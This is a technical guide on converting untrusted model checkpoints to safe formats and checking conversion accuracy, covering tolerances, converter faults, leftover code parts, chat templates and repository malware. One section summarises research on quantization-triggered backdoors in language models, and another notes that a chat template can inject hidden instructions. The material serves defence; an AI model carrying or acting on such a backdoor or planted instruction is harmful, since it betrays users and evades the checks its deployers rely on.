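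Code that measures small divergences can itself be inaccurate. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that PyTorch's own function, used at 16-bit precision, underestimated the mean divergence of two nearly lossless models by 19.0% and 4.4%. It also gave negative values for many tokens, which is impossible for a KL divergence. Calculating the divergence directly from the logits was much more accurate. llama.cpp has a tool for measuring KL divergence, but the saved logits take up 11 GiB for LLaMA 2 and 37 GiB for LLaMA 3 on a standard test text, according to Debian's copy of its instructions.

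Output measures can't replace task scores. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 69 quantized versions of two language models. Across all versions, higher KL divergence from the original model correlated with lower benchmark scores (−0.72 and −0.86). Among the versions closest to the original, the correlation was zero for one model and statistically insignificant for the other, and top-1 agreement predicted scores no better. KL divergence mostly reflects how many answers change, not whether they get better or worse.

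Task scores can also miss changes in individual answers. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model on 31,275 questions. Its 4-bit GGUF version gave only six fewer correct answers than the original, but 436 answers had changed from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed counting such "flips" alongside accuracy.

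A small set of difficult inputs can catch most of these changes with little computation. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, picked the 200 inputs on which the original model's top two answers were closest, and flagged a converted model if its top answer changed on any of them. This caught all 46 converted models that changed at least 0.5% of decisions in the full test, and flagged none of the exact conversions. With 200 random inputs, the same rule missed some of the 46.

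### Setting a tolerance

Computers round after each floating-point operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Software may divide a long sum differently depending on the processor or the batch size (the number of inputs it handles at once). The company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), identifies changing batch sizes as the main reason language-model services give varying answers.

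These differences can be large enough to affect a benchmark. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) reports that one model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 8.39% on four GPUs. Hardware matters even more for models that calculate with 8-bit integers (INT8). *Is INT8 Portable?* (2026) compares the same file on different devices. The devices agreed on all 1,000 test predictions at 32-bit precision, but on only 958 to 965 in INT8 when they used different integer routines.

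An organisation can measure this noise and use it to set a tolerance:

1. Choose a fixed set of inputs, including some that the model finds difficult.
2. Run the unconverted model several times, changing the batch size, the hardware or the server instance between runs.
3. For each output measure, record the largest difference between any two runs.
4. Expect an ONNX graph at unchanged precision to stay close to this range, and investigate if it doesn't.
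5. For a quantized model, report how far it exceeds the range, and decide separately whether that loss is acceptable.

Repeating the same run isn't enough to set a tolerance. Rane's original models gave identical logits every time, which would imply a tolerance of zero. But the logits differed by up to 0.0045 among 34 correct conversions at 32-bit precision, and no decisions changed.

Blagojevich and Sunderland's results show how the noise compares with the effect of quantization. They tested two models that choose from fixed lists of answers, on 2,400 decisions each, with three programs for running models (Transformers, vLLM and llama.cpp). FP8 and NVFP4 are 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats, and Q8_0 and Q4_K_M are 8-bit and 4-bit GGUF types.

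| Change | Decisions changed, 9B model | Decisions changed, 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Batch size from 1 to 8 in Transformers, 16-bit | 8 | 15 |
| Switch from Transformers to vLLM or llama.cpp, 16-bit | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Quantization to Q8_0 | 21 | 25 |
| Quantization to FP8 | 51 | 39 |
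| Quantization to Q4_K_M | 139 | 84 |
| Quantization to NVFP4 | 139 | 136 |

The 4-bit effects are clearly larger than the noise, but someone who tests Q8_0 only once could easily mistake one for the other. Blagojevich and Sunderland recommend running the original and quantized models in the same program, and restarting the quantized one more than once. Three instances of the 27B model in NVFP4 differed from one another by 4, 22 and 22 decisions, so a single restart could have made the noise look five times smaller than it was.

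Fixed limits taken from other work are only a starting point. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models kept their accuracy as long as the KL divergence stayed below 0.01. Those tests added noise to the models, whereas a converter fault may affect mainly a few inputs.

### How converters fail

Jajal and colleagues studied 200 resolved bug reports about the converters from PyTorch and TensorFlow to ONNX. The converter crashed in 56% of them and produced a model that gave wrong results in 33%. About three quarters of the faults were in the step that replaces each operation with its ONNX equivalent. Crashes came mostly from incompatible software versions and from mishandled data types. Type problems were also the main cause of wrong models, followed by errors in the converters' own algorithms.

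Jajal and colleagues also ran the converters, because bug reports don't show how often conversion fails. They tried 1,761 real models from Hugging Face with both converters, and 3,544 artificial models built from random combinations of operations.

| Outcome | Real models (3,522 attempts) | Artificial models (3,544 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in Hugging Face's export tool | 798 | Not used |
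| Failed in the converter | 85 | 802 |
| Converted but would not load | 46 | 1,498 |
| Loaded but gave different outputs | 20 | 320 |
| Succeeded | 2,573 | 924 |

Conversion seldom changed real models silently, but unusual architectures are riskier. Nearly all the artificial models whose outputs differed after conversion contained a sequence of operations that never occurred in the correctly converted ones, and the converters' own test suites covered few such sequences.

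Jajal and colleagues counted outputs as different if they differed by 0.0000001 or more, a very strict limit taken from PyTorch. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers above 1 are further apart than that, so outputs in that range must match exactly, and ordinary rounding can be counted as a fault. The tool that generated the artificial models allows 0.001, which is ten thousand times looser.

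Newer work suggests that exact conversions have become dependable but quantized ones vary a lot. All 34 of Rane's conversions at strict 32-bit precision reproduced every decision. In INT8, the image model EfficientNet changed 17% of its decisions with one converter and 98% with another. An accuracy test would catch both of these but miss ONNX Runtime's INT8 version of ResNet 50, another image model, which changed 4.07% of decisions but lost only 0.15 points of accuracy. The result also depended on which 256 sample images were used to choose the scales, and two versions made with different samples disagreed on 3.44% of inputs.

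Rane also found five converter defects, two of which appeared only when the finished model was loaded. NVIDIA's TensorRT allows less precise arithmetic by default, which changed up to nine of 7,854 decisions in what looked like a 32-bit conversion.

The software that runs a converted model can have bugs of its own. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) describes two weeks of automated testing that found 56 previously unknown bugs, 16 of them in ONNX Runtime.

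### Behaviour that appears only after quantization

Rounding can also change a model in ways an attacker planned. Egashira and colleagues showed that someone can publish a model that behaves normally at full precision but harmfully once someone else quantizes it to GGUF. In one experiment, 99.9% of the code written by the full-precision model had no detected security flaws, compared with 20.0% for the 4-bit version. The two versions scored almost the same on a general knowledge test, at 65.7 and 64.6.

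The quantizer works correctly in this attack. Many different sets of full-precision weights round to the same quantized weights, so a model that is harmless at full precision isn't guaranteed to stay harmless once quantized. An organisation's own pipeline could therefore activate the harmful behaviour, and rebuilding the file would give exactly the same result.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione et al., 2026) extended the attack to translation models. In the paper's test, translations never confused friendly and hostile forces at 16-bit precision, but reversed them in up to 85% of cases after quantization. The effect varied between quantization methods, so a model that passes testing in one 4-bit format may still show the backdoor in another.

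Several defences exist, but none is complete. Egashira and colleagues found that adding random noise to the weights before quantization can disrupt the attack, although the right amount differs between models and too much harms performance. Seo and colleagues add a small correction to each quantized layer, calculated by comparing it with the full-precision layer on harmless text. A compact version of the correction needs about 3.2% more memory. In one test it cut the share of harmful requests that a model fulfilled from 84% to 10%. The full-precision model fulfilled 2%.

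This defence assumes that the full-precision model is harmless. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes another defence, based on the difference between the two sets of weights, but states that it doesn't guarantee protection against backdoors already active at full precision.

The person who quantizes the model can also be the attacker. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) suggests that a defender who has the original could check whether the weights changed by more than normal rounding. But Liu and Tsai found that a targeted change could evade their statistical test, so quantizing the model in-house is safer than downloading a quantized copy.

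An organisation should therefore test the file it will deploy, in the same program and on the same type of hardware. It should test both safety and accuracy, and do so separately for each quantized version. Even then, tests can reveal only the behaviour they are designed to detect.

### A lossless reference and its derived versions

All these tests need an original to compare with, which is a good reason to convert in two steps. The organisation first makes a lossless safetensors copy and keeps it as the reference. It then derives every GGUF, lower-precision or ONNX version directly from that copy, because rounding an already rounded file adds a second error.

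With this arrangement, only the first step has to open the untrusted checkpoint. If someone finds a bug in a quantizer or needs a new format, the organisation can start again from the reference without unpickling anything. It can also use the reference for the defences that need full-precision weights.

The main drawback is the storage required. Blagojevich and Sunderland give these file sizes for their two models in GGUF. A safetensors reference with the same 16-bit weights would be about the size shown in the first row, and a 32-bit reference would be twice that.

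| Version | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 18.16 GB | 54.06 GB |
| Q8_0 | 9.66 GB | 28.73 GB |
| Q4_K_M | 5.72 GB | 16.59 GB |
| All three | 33.54 GB | 99.38 GB |

For the 27B model, storing the reference and one 4-bit version takes about 71 GB, more than four times as much as the 4-bit file alone. The reference can go on slower, cheaper storage, since staff rarely load it. The organisation can also delete any quantized file that it no longer uses and has shown it can rebuild byte for byte. It can't recover the reference from a quantized file, because rounding has discarded some of the digits.

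## Parts of a model that cannot be converted

A safetensors file holds a model's weights. To run a language model, staff also need the code that defines its layers, a tokenizer, and usually a template for formatting conversations. To resume training, they also need the state of the training program. Conversion leaves behind any of these parts that aren't plain tensors.

Some parts that cannot be converted have a safe equivalent that contains only data. An organisation can rebuild others from sources it already trusts, such as its own copy of a model library. The rest remain code in any format. The organisation can also drop any unconverted part, review it as code, isolate it whenever the model runs, or refuse the model.

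| Leftover | Group | First choice | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom architecture code | Code, unless a trusted library has the same architecture | Rebuild with the library's class | Review, isolate or refuse |
| Tokenizer | Usually has a safe equivalent | Rewrite as `tokenizer.json` | Review and isolate its code |
| Scalers, vocabularies and similar objects | Safe equivalent | Rewrite as JSON | Rebuild with the library's class |
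| Chat template | Code in a small language | Rebuild from the original developer's copy | Review, and run it in a sandbox |
| Scikit-learn pipeline | Safe equivalent for standard steps | Rewrite in skops or ONNX format | Retrain, isolate or refuse |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Safe equivalent | Rewrite in the library's native format | Isolate or refuse |
| Keras Lambda layer | Code | Rebuild with a built-in layer | Review, isolate or refuse |
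| Optimizer, scheduler and random-number state | Safe equivalent | Drop | Rewrite as tensors and JSON |
| `training_args.bin` | Not needed to run the model | Drop | Copy the settings into JSON |

MLflow, an open-source platform for tracking and serving models, can block many of the code-containing parts that conversion leaves behind. According to MLflow's *Pickle-Free Model format*, setting `MLFLOW_ALLOW_MODEL_CODE_EXECUTION=false` in version 3.18.0 or later blocks pickled models, models with their own code directory, and Transformers models with custom components. It also blocks models for LlamaIndex, a library that connects language models to documents, if their saved settings name classes to import, which is the same pattern as in the Hydra flaws.

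MLflow allows all of these by default. On the cloud platform Databricks, it also skips most of the checks, because Databricks protects stored models from unauthorised changes. That protection doesn't help if a model was already malicious when someone uploaded it.

### Architecture code

If Transformers already implements a model's architecture, staff can load the converted weights into the library's own class. Otherwise they have to set `trust_remote_code=True`, which runs code supplied with the model. Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends naming an exact commit as well, so that code can't change after someone has reviewed it.

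A safer arrangement is to copy the reviewed files into an internal Python package, so that staff can import the architecture from there and never need `trust_remote_code`. The organisation has to maintain the package, because custom code can stop working when a library it depends on changes. In October 2026, for example, a change in Transformers broke the loading of remote code in vLLM, and Hugging Face released a patch on 29 October (Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026)).

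Version 5.22.0, released the same day, began passing the `code_revision` argument to every loader in a Transformers pipeline. This argument selects the version of the remote code separately from the weights. In earlier releases, a pinned code version may not have applied to every component.

Reviewers should also check the `attn_implementation` argument. Hugging Face's *Models* explains that it can name a repository on the company's site that contains a kernel, a low-level program for part of the model's arithmetic. The kernel is also downloaded code, even if the model has a standard architecture.

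Saving the architecture as a graph avoids shipping Python code, although the exporter has to run that code once to trace the model. MLflow's pickle-free option for PyTorch uses the `.pt2` format for this. But the format still uses some pickle, because `torch.export.load` reads parts of the archive with `weights_only=False`. When code execution is turned off, MLflow checks before loading that the restricted unpickler would accept every record. This check requires PyTorch 2.10 or later.

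### Tokenizers and preprocessing objects

A tokenizer is mostly a list of text fragments and their numbers, plus rules for splitting text. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* announces that the `tokenizers` library will be the main way to run tokenizers. The library's `tokenizer.json` file stores the vocabulary and rules as data, so the tokenizers of many models need no conversion.

Some older projects pickle the tokenizer object. If it only maps words to numbers, a static parser can read the dictionary and write it to JSON. The numbers must stay the same, because each one selects a row of the model's embedding matrix. If "yes" is 17 and "no" is 18, swapping them gives the model the embedding for "no" whenever the input is "yes", even though all its weights are correct. A basic check is that no number exceeds the index of the matrix's last row.

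Models for tables of numbers often come with a pickled scaler, which adjusts each input before the model sees it:

```
scaled value = (value − mean) / standard deviation
```

A scaler subtracts the column's mean from each input and divides by the standard deviation, so with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, an input of 65 becomes 1.5. It needs only those two numbers for each column, and they fit easily in a JSON file. Leaving the scaler out is worse than an obvious failure, because the model will run on the unscaled 65 and return a plausible but wrong answer.

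Complicated preprocessing may depend on custom Python functions. The organisation can read and rewrite a short function, then test the new version on inputs with known results. If nobody can work out what a function does, the organisation should isolate it or reject the model.

### Chat templates

A chat template turns a list of messages into the single text that a language model expects, with markers showing who wrote each message. Most templates are small programs in Jinja, a language for generating text with loops and conditions. They can be stored in `tokenizer_config.json`, in a separate file, or in a GGUF file's metadata.

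Jinja templates can read attributes of Python objects. Without a sandbox, a hostile template can use those attributes to reach functions that run commands. In 2024, llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp, had this flaw (CVE-2024-34359), so a template in a GGUF file could run code. Software that renders templates should use Jinja's sandbox, as Transformers does.

The sandbox doesn't control the text a template produces. A template could add a hidden instruction to recommend a certain website whenever a user mentions passwords. The model would follow that instruction even though its weights were harmless, and comparing tensors would not detect it.

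Fine-tuned models often keep the template of the model they started from, so an organisation can compare the template with the original developer's copy and use that copy if they match. If they differ, someone should read the whole template, because a test with a few sample conversations can miss a condition triggered by a particular word. The organisation should keep one approved template and remove any other copies, since different programs may read different ones.

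### Scikit-learn pipelines

skops is a library and file format for saving scikit-learn models without pickle. It supports most scikit-learn models, including pipelines and decision trees. A skops file still names Python types, but the loader constructs only those that skops or the user trusts:

1. `get_untrusted_types` lists the types in the file that skops doesn't trust by default.
2. A reviewer decides which of them are acceptable.
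3. `load` receives the approved names and refuses any other untrusted type.

For a model that uses XGBoost inside a scikit-learn parameter search, the list contains a scoring function and two XGBoost classes. Until version 0.10, users could skip the review by passing `trusted=True`. They can still skip it by passing the whole list to `load` without checking it, as a hurried developer might well do in an automated script.

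The `skops convert` command doesn't make an untrusted pickle safe, because it loads the pickle to get the object. The skops developers advise using it only on files the user trusts absolutely. For an untrusted pipeline, the conversion worker has to rebuild the object with reviewed classes before saving it with skops.

The skops format can't store custom functions, such as one that a pipeline uses to transform its inputs, or arbitrary types from compiled extensions. Most functions from NumPy and SciPy do work. Loading a model in a different scikit-learn version may fail or change the model's behaviour, and the skops developers recommend retraining instead.

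Reviewing types has also failed before. According to Positive Technologies' *Unknown · Scikit-Learn · CVE-2025-54412*, in skops 0.11.0 and earlier the listed types could differ from the function the loader called. An attacker could therefore run code even when the user had approved only harmless-looking names.

Scikit-learn's developers rate ONNX as the most secure of the formats they recommend. It suits an organisation that only needs predictions, but it doesn't support every model, and nobody can recover the original Python object from it. skops is better for staff who need to inspect or modify the pipeline.

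Some pipelines come with a SHAP explainer, an object that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. MLflow's explainers remain pickles even if the model inside is in skops format. The organisation can usually drop the explainer and create a new one from the converted model and some sample data.

### Gradient-boosted trees

Gradient-boosted trees are easier to convert because they are just data. Each branch compares one input with a threshold, each leaf holds a number, and the model adds up the numbers from all its trees. XGBoost can save this structure as JSON, LightGBM as text, and CatBoost in its own binary format or as JSON.

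Getting from a pickle to one of these formats need not involve unpickling. When Python pickles a LightGBM model, the library puts the complete text version of the trees into the file. A static parser can extract that text, and LightGBM can load it directly:

```python
import lightgbm

model = lightgbm.Booster(model_str=extracted_text)
model.save_model("model.txt")
```

XGBoost pickles contain a block of bytes in XGBoost's own format, so the worker has to pass it to XGBoost's reader. In both cases the library parses text or bytes that an attacker may have written, so this step should run in the isolated worker.

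Native files store the trees but omit some other parts of the model, such as a custom objective function written in Python. They also omit the list of class names that a LightGBM classifier keeps outside its trees. Without that list, the model may return probabilities in the right order, but users can't tell which one means "fraud". The organisation should save any such list as JSON next to the model.

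### Keras Lambda layers

A Lambda layer's code is usually Python bytecode, the compiled form of a function. A reviewer can decode it in the isolated worker and print its instructions with Python's `dis` module, without running the function. The worker needs the Python version that produced the bytecode, because the instructions differ between versions. Python's bytecode decoder can crash on hostile input.

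Many Lambda functions are short enough to replace. If one divides pixel values by 255, for example, the organisation can use Keras's built-in `Rescaling` layer instead. A Lambda layer normally has no trained weights, so replacing it does not change the converted tensors. The new model then loads with Keras's safe mode on.

### Training state

An organisation that only wants to run a model can drop all of the model's training state. Fine-tuning on new data usually starts with a fresh optimizer, so the old state matters mainly for resuming an interrupted training run.

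Most of an optimizer's state consists of tensors. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, storing them as 32-bit numbers takes:

```
7,000,000,000 × 2 × 4 bytes = 56 GB
```

The Adam optimizer's state includes two running averages for each parameter, which at 32-bit precision take up four times as much space as the model's 16-bit weights. A converter can write the averages to safetensors and the remaining settings, such as the learning rate, to JSON. PyTorch usually identifies the parameters in this state by number rather than name, so the converter must also preserve their order. If it swaps two parameters of the same shape, training will resume without an error but with the wrong averages.

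The scheduler, which changes the learning rate during training, usually needs only a few numbers. If it uses a custom function, someone has to supply that function from trusted code.

The random-number state is also data, but training programs often pickle it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2288* (2026) describes a flaw in how the Transformers `Trainer` class loaded this file, `rng_state.pth`. On PyTorch versions below 2.6, `Trainer` loaded it without restriction, so resuming training from an attacker's checkpoint could run code even if the weights were in safetensors format. Transformers' *Fix unsafe torch.load() in _load_rng_state allowing arbitrary code execution* notes that every other `torch.load` call in the same source file was already restricted. Transformers 5.0.0 fixes the flaw. Leaving the file out avoids the problem, but the resumed run will then draw different random numbers from the original.

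`training_args.bin` is a pickled object with the settings of a past training run. The model runs without it. If a researcher wants to know the learning rate, a static parser can read the value and write it to JSON.

### The second pickle in MeloTTS

Some unconverted parts of a model are discovered only when it runs. The two models from MeloTTS, a text-to-speech library, that failed under PickleBall had main checkpoints that loaded, since the library's models needed only three imported callables and two invoked ones. According to Kellas and colleagues, they failed only when the test generated speech and PickleBall blocked a callable in a second pickle.

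PyTorch's restricted unpickler loaded all eight MeloTTS models in the test, but this doesn't show that the second file was safe. Kellas and colleagues say only that they tried to load each model, so the test may never have loaded the second file. An organisation that converted just the main checkpoints would have had eight valid safetensors files and two models that still depended on pickle.

To find such loads, an organisation can run the converted model with unpickling disabled. In old documentation for Diffusers, its image-generation library, Hugging Face suggests replacing `torch.load` with a function that raises an error. This misses code that calls Python's `pickle` module directly, so a more thorough test blocks that as well:

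```python
import pickle
import sys
import torch

def refuse(*args, **kwargs):
    raise RuntimeError("blocked an attempt to load a pickle")

torch.load = refuse
pickle.load = refuse
pickle.loads = refuse

def watch(event, args):
    if event == "pickle.find_class":
        raise RuntimeError(f"blocked a pickle import: {args}")

sys.addaudithook(watch)

# import the model library and run the model below this line
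```

The last part uses Python's audit events, which report certain sensitive operations. Python raises the event `pickle.find_class` when its unpickler looks up a callable by name. Checking for this event catches many loads that don't go through the three replaced functions, including loads by joblib.

The test needs some care:

- It should start before the model library, which may otherwise keep its own reference to the original functions.
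- It should run without a network connection and with an empty download cache, so that an attempt to fetch another file also causes an error.
- It should cover every language and feature that staff will use. Only two of the eight MeloTTS models had the problem, so a test of one model could easily have missed it.
- It may raise false alarms, because Python also uses pickle to pass objects between processes.

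The test finds pickle loads in a trusted library, but it is not a security barrier because malicious code in the same process could undo it. When it finds a load, the organisation should treat the second file as another untrusted checkpoint. After converting that file, the organisation has to change the library's code to read the new one.

### Old pickles beside the converted file

The old pickles that publishers leave beside their safetensors files are easy to overlook. Kellas and colleagues, for example, found one in the `original` subfolder of Llama 3.1's repository. An organisation that copies a whole repository into its registry also copies any pickles in it.

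If a pickle copy of the model remains, a loader may use it without warning. Transformers loads safetensors files if they are available, but its `use_safetensors` argument has no fixed default, so it may load the pickle if the safetensors file is missing or misnamed. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the argument also becomes `False` if the safetensors package isn't installed. Hugging Face's download library has a similar fallback. In a February 2024 discussion, the developer bmuskalla implemented a sequence that looks for a safetensors file first, then `pytorch_model.bin`, and raises an error only if both are missing.

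| Software | Default behaviour | Setting that refuses the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Safetensors if available, otherwise a pickle with `weights_only=True` | `use_safetensors=True` |
| Diffusers | Safetensors if available | `use_safetensors=True` |
| MLflow | Allows pickled models | `MLFLOW_ALLOW_MODEL_CODE_EXECUTION=false` |
| `torch.load` | Restricted unpickler since version 2.6 | None, but `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` forces the restricted unpickler |

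The PyTorch variable is useful because it also overrides libraries that turn the restriction off in their own code, as flair does. For a Transformers model in the internal registry, a strict call looks like this:

```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM

model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "/models/example",
    use_safetensors=True,
    weights_only=True,
    trust_remote_code=False,
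    local_files_only=True,
)
```

The last argument stops the loader from downloading anything, including the converted copies that Transformers has been able to fetch from the public site since a 2023 change by Hugging Face.

Users may remove a strict setting when it causes an error. In the forum thread *Can't use safetensors in the tutorial*, a model failed to load for someone following a Diffusers tutorial with `use_safetensors=True` but worked without it. The error message was confusing because it listed a safetensors file among the available weights.

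Image-generation models also have several components, each with its own weights. The error message in *OSError* (huanxve, 2024) lists pickle files for two text encoders, an image decoder and the main network. Converting only the main network would leave the other three as pickles.

The registry should therefore contain no pickles for a loader to fall back on. It can accept a short list of expected file names, such as `config.json`, `tokenizer.json` and the safetensors files, and reject everything else. It should also check file contents, since an extension like `.bin` does little to identify the format. Hugging Face shows the imports of each pickle file on its site, which helps reviewers spot leftover pickles before downloading.

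### Malware in a repository's scripts

In May 2026, malware spread through scripts in a Hugging Face repository, without using the model weights. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run `start.bat` or `loader.py`.

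`loader.py` first printed fake training output to look like a normal model script. A function whose name suggested a checksum test then fetched a command from a public website and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this installed a program that stole passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other files. Because the command was on another site, the attacker could change it without editing the repository.

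The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed two patterns typical of automatically generated names. Popularity is therefore a poor reason to trust a model, and the download count is not a reliable estimate of how many people ran the malware.

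Converting the weights would not have stopped this attack, because the victims ran the script themselves. HiddenLayer also found six repositories from another account with a nearly identical script. Five had "GGUF" in their names, so a user looking for a non-executable format could have picked one of them.

A conversion pipeline helps only if it also limits what else reaches staff. The fetcher should download weights and data files but leave out scripts, batch files and installation instructions. Staff need to get models from the internal registry, since someone who follows a public README on a work laptop bypasses the pipeline. If an architecture needs a Python file from the publisher, that file should go through code review like any other software.

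### Behaviour trained into the weights

An attacker can also train harmful behaviour into a model. For example, a traffic-sign classifier could learn to recognise stop signs correctly except when they carry a certain sticker. This backdoor is stored in ordinary tensors, so lossless conversion preserves it. Matching hashes would show only that the converter had copied the tensors accurately, including the backdoor.

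An organisation can't delete a backdoor in a model's weights as it would a pickle file, because the backdoor is usually spread over many of the weights that make the model useful. Further training may weaken it but doesn't guarantee its removal, and quantization can activate a backdoor.

The remaining choices depend on how the organisation plans to use the model. The organisation can prefer publishers that document their training, and it can test the model on its own tasks, including unusual inputs. Tests may still miss a trigger that only the attacker knows, so a model from an unknown source shouldn't approve payments or run commands without an independent check. If the task doesn't allow such a check, the organisation should refuse the model.
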